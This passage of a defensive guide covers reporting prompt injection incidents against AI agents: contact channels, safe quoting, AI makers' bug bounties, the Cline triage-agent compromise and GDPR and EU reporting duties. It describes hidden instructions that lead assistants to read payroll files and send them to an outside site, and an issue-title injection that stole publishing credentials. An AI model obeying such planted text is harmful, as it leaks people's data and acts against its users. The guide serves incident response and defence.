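The main reason not to write to the owner is that they may be the attacker. They could delete the malicious text and the server's logs, or reword the text to avoid detection. Some attackers watch for people inspecting their work. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* (Çetin, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2016) examines websites hacked by a criminal network called Asprox. The attackers kept a shared list of visitors' IP addresses, and the hacked sites showed anyone on the list an error message instead of the malicious file.

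Saving the raw email or page before writing to the owner removes much of this risk. The owner could still destroy records that only they hold, such as login histories, and would still learn who found the text. The report can limit what they learn by describing only the text and leaving out whether an agent read it or what the agent did.

The right choice depends on what the investigator has found out about the source:

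| Finding | What to do |
|---|---|
| Someone hijacked the mailbox or site | Tell the owner as soon as the evidence is safe, through a channel the hijacker can't read |
| A user posted the text on someone else's site | Report the post to the site's operator, and don't contact the account that posted it |
| The owner placed the text deliberately, as an attack | Don't contact the owner. Report the site or account to the companies that provide its hosting, domain or email |
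| Unknown | Contact someone at the organisation other than the apparent author, and describe only the text |

Warning the sender or site owner takes less evidence than accusing them. The investigator can say "Your email contained this text" without first proving that the account or site was hijacked, because the statement is true whoever wrote the text. If the source is unknown and no real organisation is behind the site, the hosting company is a safer first contact than an anonymous owner.

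Deliberate text that isn't an attack rarely needs a report. Someone who has hidden a line on their blog to deter AI crawlers already knows it's there, so the simplest response is to keep the agent off that site. But a business whose "Summarize with AI" button plants a recommendation may not know what its plugin does, so a polite message is reasonable.

### Where to send the report

It makes sense to start with the person most likely to act and move down this list if nothing happens:

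1. A known phone number or a second contact. The number should come from a record older than the suspect text, such as a contract, because a hijacker can change the number in an email signature. A second contact is useful if the first might have written the text.

2. The site's security.txt file. Foudil and Shafranovich (2022), in *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure*, define this format, also known as RFC 9116. An organisation puts the file on its website at /.well-known/security.txt. API Evangelist, a site about software interfaces, lists its fields, which include a contact, an expiry date and preferred languages. Someone who has taken over the web server can edit the file, so it is worth comparing it with an archived copy.

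3. Standard mailboxes. Crocker (1997), in *Mailbox Names for Common Services, Roles and Functions*, a standard known as RFC 2142, set out addresses that organisations should have in common. The useful ones here are security@, abuse@ and webmaster@, followed by the organisation's domain. They aren't safe if the attacker controls the whole mail system.

4. The platform's report form. This is the best route for a review, comment, job posting or shared document. The report should link to the exact post.

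5. The hosting company and the registrar, which is the company that registered the domain. An investigator can find both through RDAP, a lookup service that has largely replaced the older WHOIS. Looking up the domain gives the registrar, and looking up the site's IP address gives the operator of the network it runs on.

6. The mail provider, if the attacker used an account at a large email service. The provider can suspend the account, and it needs the message's headers to find it.

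7. Browser and search blocklists. These warn visitors away from dangerous pages. A mistaken report could cost an innocent business its visitors, so this suits pages that are clearly harmful and whose owner hasn't responded.

A report to a hosting company may reach the site's owner, because hosts normally pass complaints to their customers. Some sites use a service such as Cloudflare, so their IP address leads to that service instead of the host. When Çetin and colleagues reported hacked sites to Cloudflare, it gave them the host's contact details and forwarded their reports to both the host and the site owner. If the owner may be the attacker, the investigator should ask what the company forwards before giving it any details.

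According to PhishFort's *Malware Takedown Process*, a page from a company that sells takedown services, contracts with the internet body ICANN have since April 2024 required registrars of domains such as .com to respond promptly once they have clear evidence that a domain is used for abuse. The contracts don't specify the action or a deadline. They name five forms of abuse, including malware, and it isn't clear that a hidden instruction to an AI agent would count as any of them. National domains follow their own rules.

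Blocklists raise the same problem. In the period that Li and colleagues studied, Google's Safe Browsing flagged pages that installed malware on visitors' computers, while its search team flagged scams and pages that deceived search engines. Text addressed to AI agents may do none of these things. The categories on reporting forms change, so the investigator should first look for one that covers prompt injection or attacks on AI systems. If there isn't one, the report can go under the harm the text would cause. An instruction to install a malicious package fits under malware, and a demand for payment fits under fraud. The description should explain how to see the text, or a reviewer may open the page, find nothing wrong and close the case.

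### How well reports work

Researchers have run several experiments on telling website owners that their sites are hacked or vulnerable. None of those described here involved reports of prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence of how owners would respond to such a report. But the situations are similar, since in both a stranger tells the owner about a problem the owner can't easily see.

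Detailed reports seem to speed up cleanup. Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, used malware reports submitted by the public to StopBadware, a non-profit, over two months in 2011. A day after a detailed notice, 32% of sites were clean, compared with 13% of sites that got no notice. After 16 days the figures were 62% and 45%. Notices with minimal descriptions worked about as well as sending none, and a second notice from another source had no further effect.

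Li and colleagues' 16-day comparison was small, with 53 sites that received a detailed notice and 45 without one. With groups this small, the difference of about 18 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 37, so by itself it could be due to chance.

Çetin and colleagues repeated the comparison with 486 hacked sites. They randomly assigned each site to a control group or to one of three senders: a lone researcher with a Gmail address, a Dutch university or StopBadware. Each sender sent the same notice to the site's owner and its hosting company. The attackers changed their methods during the study, so the researchers analysed the periods before and after the change separately.

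| Sender | Clean after 16 days, December 2014 | Clean after 16 days, January 2015 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 35% | 26% |
| Lone researcher | 70% | 49% |
| University | 65% | 44% |
| StopBadware | 81% | 48% |

Notices clearly helped in both periods. The differences between the three senders weren't statistically significant, and StopBadware's lead in the first period was based on only 20 sites. An ordinary company can therefore reasonably send the report itself instead of finding a well-known organisation to do it.

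Fewer sites were clean in the second period, when visitors could see the malicious content only by using the complete link from a scam email. Çetin and colleagues think the infections had become harder to find and remove. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that only 12% of sites that secretly redirected some visitors recovered within 60 days, possibly because the attackers hid the redirect from the owners. Hidden instructions could well cause the same difficulty.

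The notices from Çetin and colleagues also linked to a page of advice on removing the malware, but only about 9% of hosting companies and 7% of owners opened it, so the essential facts should be in the message itself. A live demonstration doesn't seem necessary, since *Make notifications great again*, a study of badly configured name servers, found that demonstrations worked no better than plain messages.

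### Reaching the right person

A report only helps if someone reads it. Li and colleagues analysed 760,935 website hijackings that Google detected between July 2014 and June 2015. Some owners had signed up for Search Console, Google's service for people who run websites, and received a direct message with examples of the harmful code. Among sites flagged by Safe Browsing, 82% of those with a direct message recovered, compared with 55% of those with only browser and search warnings and an email to the domain's registered contact. Among sites flagged by the search team, 77% recovered with a direct message and 43% with only a search warning.

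The direct message probably explains most of the gap. This wasn't a randomised experiment, and owners who sign up for such a service may be more capable, but sites whose owners had signed up and got no message recovered only slightly more often than the rest (28% against 24% after two weeks for Safe Browsing).

Reports from strangers do much worse. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, found more than 44,000 websites with known security flaws and divided them into five equal groups. They wrote to standard mailboxes for the first group, registered domain contacts for the second, hosting companies for the third and national or international response teams for the fourth, and sent no notice for the fifth. Of 35,832 reports, only 2,064 (5.8%) verifiably reached someone. When an owner read a report, the chance of a fix was about 40%, so about 2% of the reports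 led to a fix by someone known to have read them. The true number of readers could be higher, because the researchers could count only people who replied or opened the full report.

In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) notified thousands of parties about security problems in their networks. They had trouble finding the right contacts, and many people who read the full report didn't fix the problem. Finding contacts at scale was still a tough challenge in 2025, according to *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*.

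If an email gets no response, other ways of contacting the owner may not work any better. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2018) emailed six versions of a notice to the owners of over 24,000 domains. Spam filters blocked some of the emails, and some recipients distrusted the message or put off the fix. The researchers then tried phone calls, letters, contact forms and social media, and none looked more promising than email. However, they used these methods only on owners who had ignored the emails and had never heard of them. A supplier is far more likely to take a call from a customer than from a stranger.

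*Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on hosting companies. It analyses 1.3 million complaints from the records of a company that had a reputation for tolerating abuse and had been raided by Dutch investigators. The company notified the customer concerned in 2.6% of cases, or 9.7% excluding copyright complaints. It was most responsive to organisations that could hurt its business or that checked their reports carefully. For instance, 72% of phishing reports from the security firm Netcraft led to a notification. In one copyright case, the company offered to move a customer's server to an address that looked "more offshore" instead of stopping the activity.

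Most hosts are presumably better than that one, but even an honest host has a lot of complaints to read. Jhaveri et al. estimate in *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* that an average-sized provider can easily receive thousands a day.

In the study by Çetin and colleagues, sites that recovered after a notice typically did so within four days. If the text is still there after about a week and no one has replied, the investigator can move to the next channel. The page is also worth checking again a month after the owner removes the text, because Li and colleagues found that attackers hijacked 12% of recovered sites again within 30 days. Those owners had probably removed the harmful content without fixing the weakness that let the attacker in.

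### A model report

This example is for the supplier in the invented invoice case. It assumes that the hidden text asks for staff files and that someone has already phoned the supplier and agreed on a safe address for the report.

> Subject: Hidden text in your email of 1 October
>
> On 1 October 2026 at 16:12 (UTC+1), we received an email from your accounts address with the subject "Invoice 2207" and message ID 7F3A-2207. It contains hidden instructions for AI assistants to find staff files and send their contents to an outside website. Your mail system sent the email, but we don't know who wrote the instructions. They are in white text directly below the payment terms heading. To see them, please switch off any AI assistant, open your sent copy and select everything under that heading. Please save the sent copy and your login records before you change anything, then check whether anyone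 else has used the mailbox and whether other customers received the text. We can give you a picture of the wording. Please don't reply by email. Instead, please call Dana Price on the main number shown on our purchase orders and quote reference H-1.

The report doesn't mention the payroll file or the thirteen assistants because the supplier doesn't need those facts to search its own mailbox, and a hijacker might be reading the mail sent there. The request to save records comes before the request to investigate because someone who has just heard about a break-in may start deleting things.

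For a web page, the investigator should give the full address instead of a message ID and explain whether the text is in the visible page, a comment in the source or an HTTP header. If the address contains private data, as the 1,900-character query string in the invoice case might, the investigator should cut the address off at the question mark.

### Quoting the text safely

A report that quotes the hidden text can become a prompt injection itself if the recipient's AI assistant reads incoming mail. A mail filter that scans for injections might also quarantine the report before anyone sees it.

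Leaving the suspicious text out of the report is safest. Most owners can find it from a precise location and a description in the reporter's own words, as in the model report. If the owner needs to search for other copies, three or four harmless words from the text are usually enough.

Some recipients will need the exact wording, for example to compare it with a plugin's code. Sending a picture of the text keeps the instructions out of the body of the email, but many AI models can read text in images, so this only lowers the risk. A password-protected file is safer because an assistant can't read it without the password, which the reporter can give by phone. Mail filters often block such files, and people are rightly suspicious of unexpected attachments, so the reporter should first tell the recipient about the file and agree on how to send it.

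Other common precautions offer little protection. Security researchers often write web addresses in a broken form to prevent accidental clicks, but a language model can still understand them. It may also decode base64. Putting the text in quotation marks under a warning not to follow it works only if the model follows the warning, and Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can affect a model more than the markers around it.

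The subject line should never contain any of the suspicious text, because an assistant may read subject lines even when it doesn't open the messages. A link to a copy of the text is also risky if the assistant can fetch web pages. Online report forms need the same care, since the company may use a language model to sort submissions.

### Whether the agent should send the report

Having an agent write to the sender as soon as it detects an injection is usually a bad idea, even though it saves the user work. A reply confirms that the address is in use and that an AI agent reads its mail. The attacker could then send several versions of the injection and infer that the agent caught those that got a reply and may have followed one that didn't.

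The agent's context may also contain other people's emails, file names or account details, and these could end up in its explanation of what happened. The context also includes the suspect text, which could contain a false "security contact" or a request for the whole session as evidence. Looking up the right address is also risky, because the attacker may have written the security.txt file on a hostile site.

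An attacker could also use automatic reports against someone else. If they put a rival company's name and contact details on a page of crude injections, every agent that detected the injections might send that company an accusation.

Automating reports saves effort when there are many to send, for example if a security firm scans the web and finds hundreds of affected sites. But hosts may ignore reports they can tell are automatic. In the records that Bijmans and colleagues studied, at least 57,562 complaints came from a program called Fail2Ban, which reports repeated failed logins, and these rarely led to any action. Another operator's software sent 30,467 complaints about spam comments and never got a response. Automatic reporting also creates duplicates. In the invoice case, thirteen assistants could each report the same email.

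Having a person approve each draft still saves most of the time that full automation would. Ordinary software can fill in the time, location and message ID from the saved records, and a language model with no tools can suggest a description of what the text tries to do. A person then checks the recipient against an older record, reads the draft as plain text so that nothing in it is hidden, and sends it from their own account. At ten minutes each, reporting all 285 sites that Khodayari and colleagues found would take about 48 hours, which is a lot for one person but manageable for a security team. Someone with hundreds of drafts may stop reading them carefully, so it helps to group the sites by hosting company and send each company one report.

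Agents can still automatically alert their own organisation. An alert sent to a fixed internal address, containing only the session ID and the location of the suspect text, gives the attacker nothing and doesn't rely on the agent to decide whom to contact.

### Phoning the supplier in the invoice case

In the invented invoice case, nobody should reply to the email. If someone has hijacked the supplier's mailbox, they could read the reply, delete it and answer in the name of the supplier's employee. If that employee wrote the hidden text, the reply would go to the person responsible. All thirteen users need to know this, since any of them might email the supplier a warning.

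One person should phone instead, using the number in the accounts system after checking that nobody has changed it recently. The best person to ask for is a director or whoever runs the supplier's IT, not the employee named on the email. The discovery came at 14:30 on a Friday, so the call should happen that afternoon if possible. Before the call, the administrator should save the raw email and check that the text didn't come from an earlier message sent by the investigator's own company.

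The caller can keep it short: "An email from your accounts address contained hidden text that we don't think you meant to send. Who handles security for you, and where can we safely send the details?" The caller should also read out the bank details on the invoice and ask the supplier to confirm them, because someone with access to the mailbox could have changed those too. The model report then goes to the address the supplier gives. If a hijacker might control the mail system that sent the email, that address should be on a different system.

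Whoever runs the site at the unknown web address probably gains from the attack, so the investigator shouldn't contact them. Reporting the site to its host and registrar might get it shut down, but it could also alert the operator and lead to the loss of server logs showing what arrived there. The investigator should therefore speak to the authorities first, unless other people's data is clearly still going to the site.

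## Telling the agent's maker, affected people and the authorities

The company that makes the agent can search its logs for the same wording, find other customers whose agents read it, and block the pattern for all of them. It can also fix the tool through which the data leaked. A supplier, however, can remove hidden text only from its own mail.

An agent may have several makers. In the invented invoice case, one company might have trained the model, a second built the assistant and a third supplied the mail connector. The report should normally go to the company that sold the assistant, which knows whose components it uses. If the accounts team's employer built the assistant, the employer is responsible for much of the repair. Microsoft's bounty programme for participants in a hacking event in early 2026 excluded flaws in insecurely designed agents that users had built themselves.

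### What each maker accepts

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft pay outsiders who report flaws. The rules of their bounty programmes are a good guide to which injections each company wants to hear about.

OpenAI (2026) covers prompt injection most explicitly. On 25 March it launched a programme for safety problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities, and it listed injections that hijack a victim's agent first. Google started a separate programme for AI flaws in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples: an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

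| Maker | Where to report | Injections it accepts | Proof it wants | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bug bounty form on HackerOne, a platform for such reports | Not named; the programme covers flaws in infrastructure and code | Reproducible steps and a working demonstration | Jailbreaks and other problems with the model's content |
| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty | Outside text that makes a victim's agent do harm or leak data | The attack works at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks |
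| Google | AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Those that change a victim's account or data, or steal data | A clear security impact, for the most serious category | Jailbreaks and content problems, which go through the product's feedback form |
| Microsoft | Researcher portal of its security response centre | Those that affect someone other than the attacker | The attack works on the latest version; the conversation ID helps | Injections that affect only the attacker |

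Anthropic's policy of 7 May 2026 excludes problems with "model content and responses" and never mentions prompt injection, so it could be unclear where an injection report belongs. It makes sense to describe the tool call and the data that was sent out, and to say little about the model's answer. Ordinary users can also report safety problems to Anthropic at usersafety@anthropic.com.

Makers write bounty rules for researchers, who can repeat an attack until it works reliably, but a victim usually has only one session. The invoice assistant read the payroll file in 14 of 20 replays, or 70%, which is above OpenAI's threshold, though with so few replays the true rate could be as low as 48%. The investigator would also need to count how often the assistant sent data out, because a read alone may not qualify as harm. The threshold is reasonable for deciding whom to pay, but it is a poor test of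 whether to report, because an injection that works one time in five would still hijack about 200 of every 1,000 agents that read it.

A customer should therefore also send an incident report through its normal support contact. The report should include the session ID, the time, the model version, the location of the hidden text and the replay counts, but not the payroll data or the full transcript, since the maker may be able to find the session by its ID. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* tells researchers to get the conversation ID by typing "/id" into the chat. In a suspected injection, someone must copy the session before anyone does this.

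Anthropic also asks reporters not to tell any third party about a vulnerability until it gives written permission. A company with a legal duty to notify can't wait for that. Anthropic aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, so a report sent on a Friday afternoon might get its first reply on Wednesday, after a 72-hour limit has passed. The request and the legal duty rarely conflict, because a data protection authority mainly needs to know whose data may have leaked and can do without the technical details of the flaw.

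### Whether an injection is a vulnerability

Microsoft classifies prompt injection as a vulnerability and rates it by its effect. The rating is Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data or act on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click at least once.

Others see injection as a known limit of language models. David C's point that language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection supports this view. A CVE number normally identifies a flaw in a particular product that the maker can fix, but nobody can say which version of a model will stop following malicious instructions.

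Both views can be right about different parts of one attack. In EchoLeak, which got a CVE number, the general weakness was that Copilot followed instructions in an email, but the leak through an image address was an ordinary flaw that Microsoft could fix. A reporter will probably get further by pointing to the part the maker can change, such as a tool that sends data without approval.

The classification affects who hears about the problem. Security teams scan their software for CVE numbers, so a flaw without one is easy to miss, especially if the maker fixes it on its own servers. If Microsoft reserved CVE numbers for critical flaws, as it did with the gap in Copilot's audit log, whether an attack requires the victim to click could determine whether customers find out. The fix would protect customers who weren't told from later attacks, but they would have no reason to check their old sessions.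 It is worth asking the maker whether it will assign a number and warn other customers whose agents read the text.

### The Cline case

Cline, which makes an open-source AI coding tool, ignored a report of an injection flaw for more than five weeks in early 2026. The researcher Adnan Khan gives a first-hand account in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), and the company gives its own in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026).

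On 21 December 2025, Cline began using a Claude-based agent to sort the problem reports people file on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, the report's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands. An attacker could therefore write a title that got the agent to install the attacker's software. That software could tamper with stored files reused by a nightly job, which had the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Khan tested the injection on his own copy of the project, and it worked every time.

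| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan files a private report on GitHub and emails Cline's listed security contact |
| 8 January | He emails a Cline developer |
| 18 January | He messages the chief executive on X |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 7 February | Khan emails Cline again and gets only a ticket number |
| 9 February | He publishes the flaw, and within 30 minutes Cline removes the agent and starts replacing credentials |
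| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan they have working Cline credentials, and he warns Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February | Someone uses an old credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool |

Cline had deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool, and left the exposed one active. It had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. Cline now tests the credential directly, and anyone who revokes an agent's credentials can do the same by trying the old one and confirming that the service refuses it.

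The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. It added only a command that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that Cline's users hadn't asked for. Rizwan calls this benign and rates the impact on users as low. The person who published the version could have delivered malware in the same way. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* repeats the security firm StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads, which appears in neither first-hand account.

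It is less clear what happened before 9 February. In the failed nightly jobs, a clean-up step had stopped without any output, a known sign of a tool Khan had published to demonstrate such attacks. Khan concluded that someone had probably tampered with the stored files. He couldn't tell whether that person had got in through the sorting agent, or whether they were an attacker or another researcher.

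Cline checked every release from 21 December to 17 February. It matched each version of its editor extensions to the source code and an authorised publishing run, and compared the earlier npm packages with the source file by file. This is strong evidence that nobody published another unauthorised version. It doesn't show who took the token or when, and Cline hasn't said. Whoever took it most likely used the injection flaw, but the evidence for that is circumstantial.

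### Which laws may apply

Several laws can require a report after an injection, and they put the duty on different companies. The table outlines the main rules, and a lawyer should confirm which apply.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Time limit | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation that decides how the data is used (the controller) | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Data protection authority |
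| GDPR, Article 34 | The controller | A breach likely to create a high risk for people | Without undue delay | The people affected |
| NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | National response team or authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, then a final report | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
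| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | Usually 15 days at most, less for the gravest cases | Market surveillance authority |
| US state breach laws | Usually the business that owns the data | Theft of listed kinds of personal data | Varies by state | Residents, and often the state attorney general |

In the invoice case, the employer is the controller of its payroll data. The assistant's maker is probably a processor, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf. Under the GDPR, a processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay, and the controller then deals with the authority.

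NIS2 applies mostly to medium-sized and large organisations. The employer has at least 60 staff, so it would be big enough, but it would also have to work in a listed sector. NIS2 is a directive, so the detailed duty is in each country's law.

The reporting rules of the Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026, and a customer's report could start the maker's 24-hour reporting period if it contains reliable evidence of an attack. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. That seems broad enough to include an agent's tendency to obey hostile text, so a maker would find it harder to dismiss an injection as a known limit of models. The rules clearly cover desktop programs and browser extensions, but they may not cover a purely online service unless a product depends on it to work.

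The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents will rarely matter before the end of 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. An assistant that summarises invoices is unlikely to be high-risk in any case, and a serious incident means something like a death, major damage or a breach of fundamental rights. Since August 2025, a separate duty under Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

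All 50 US states have breach laws, and which one applies normally depends on where the affected person lives. Most cover a name combined with something like a Social Security number or bank login, so a leaked name and salary might not count. California and New York require businesses to tell residents within 30 days of discovering a breach, with some exceptions.

Telling the police is a separate and often voluntary step. They may be able to get the company hosting the unknown web address to preserve its logs.

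### When the 72 hours start

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, says in its Guidelines 9/2022 that a controller becomes "aware" of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may first investigate briefly to find out whether there was a breach, and the reporting deadline doesn't run during that investigation.

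In the invented invoice case, suppose the employer is in Ireland and the investigator finds the payroll read and the web fetch in the trace at 17:00 on the Friday. Someone decodes the query string the following Tuesday.

| Possible start | What the employer knows | 72 hours end |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 2 October, 14:30 | An email contained hidden instructions | Monday 5 October, 14:30 |
| Friday 2 October, 17:00 | The assistant read payroll data for 60 staff without permission, then sent a long request to an unknown site | Monday 5 October, 17:00 |
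| Tuesday 6 October, 11:00 | The request contained payroll data | Friday 9 October, 11:00 |

The second starting point is the most plausible. At 14:30 nobody knew that the assistant had accessed personal data. By 17:00 the employer knew of an unauthorised read, and the GDPR's definition of a breach includes unauthorised access as well as disclosure. The web fetch makes it hard to assume that the data stayed inside the company, and so hard to argue that a read by the company's own software harmed nobody.

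Waiting for the decoded string would mean missing Monday's deadline. The employer doesn't need to finish the replays before reporting, because the duty to report doesn't depend on proving what caused the breach. Leaving the trace unread over the weekend and claiming to have become aware on Monday would also be risky, since the Board expects a prompt investigation. The safest plan is to count from 14:30 and send the first notice by Monday lunchtime.

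In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring notices only for high-risk breaches, so the current text is worth checking.

Article 33 allows the controller to provide information in stages. The first notice should cover what happened, roughly how many people and records are involved, the likely consequences, the measures taken and whom to contact. Where a fact is missing, the employer can say so:

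> At 17:00 on Friday 2 October 2026 we became aware of a personal data breach. That morning an AI assistant in our accounts department opened an email containing hidden instructions. It later read payroll data for 60 employees without permission and sent a request to an unknown website. The request was long enough to contain some of that data, but we don't yet know whether it did. We are still checking which payroll details the assistant read. The possible consequences include fraud against the employees and loss of privacy. We have blocked the assistant's outgoing tools, revoked its credentials and saved its records. Our contact is Dana Price (reference H-1). We will send an update by Friday 9 October.

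The notice doesn't blame the supplier or say that the hidden text caused the read, because the employer hasn't established either yet. Cline's message to Khan on 11 February shows the danger of claiming too much. Cline said that users didn't need to do anything, but six days later someone used the token it had failed to revoke.

The employer must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report. A verdict of "none found" for a colleague's assistant can support a decision not to notify, if the record states what was checked. "Cannot tell" is much weaker support, because the employer must be able to show that a risk is unlikely.

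### Telling the 60 staff

The employer must tell staff directly if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. Leaked bank details and identity numbers would strongly suggest high risk, since criminals can use them for fraud. The risk is less clear if only names and salaries leaked. Article 34 makes exceptions, for example if outsiders can't read the leaked data. Base64 encoding, which the query string may use, doesn't qualify because anyone can decode it.

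An early warning that turns out to be unnecessary would worry people for a few days. But the employer can reach all 60 easily, and someone who knows about the leak is less likely to fall for a call quoting their salary. It seems better to tell them once the employer has checked which fields the assistant read, without waiting for the query string:

> On Friday 2 October, an AI assistant in our accounts team read payroll information about you without permission. It had opened an email containing hidden instructions, and it may have sent some of your information to an unknown website. The information included your name, salary and bank account number. Please be suspicious of any call or message that mentions these details or asks you to change them. We won't make any change to your bank details without speaking to you in person. Dana Price can answer questions, and we will write again by Friday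 9 October.

The list of details has to match what the tool returned for each person. The message should come from a sender that staff already know and contain no links, because criminals also send fake breach notices.

### Sharing with other defenders

Other organisations may have received the same email, and they can search for it only if someone tells them what to look for. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends sharing attack methods in anonymised form after an incident.

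For the invoice case, a useful report would include the hidden text in a password-protected file, and say that it appeared in white under the payment terms. It would also give the unknown site's domain, the dates, the model version, the assistant's tools and the replay counts. A failed attack is worth sharing too, since it may work on another model. The domain and the position of the text may be more useful for searching than the wording. Khan, for example, described a silent clean-up failure, a sign that other projects can check for in their own records.

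The report should leave out the payroll data, employees' names, the session ID and everything after the question mark in the web address. It should also leave out the supplier's name unless the supplier agrees, since it may be a victim. Someone should check the hidden text for names, because an attacker may have written it for one company.

The national response team is the best first recipient because it can warn other organisations and coordinate with the police before the attacker hears about the investigation. The sender can use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of standard labels, to limit further sharing of the report. For example, TLP:AMBER restricts a report to the recipient's organisation and its clients, while TLP:CLEAR allows publication.

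A fuller account can later go to a public collection. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, with case studies that help defenders compare methods. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, which readers can search for similar cases. Its *Cline CLI* page describes an unknown actor who "reportedly" exploited the prompt injection to get Cline's credentials, and the word "reportedly" is the only sign of the doubt Khan expressed about how the actor got in. Because entries depend on the reports behind them, whoever submits a case should state separately what the records confirm and what the investigators only suspect.
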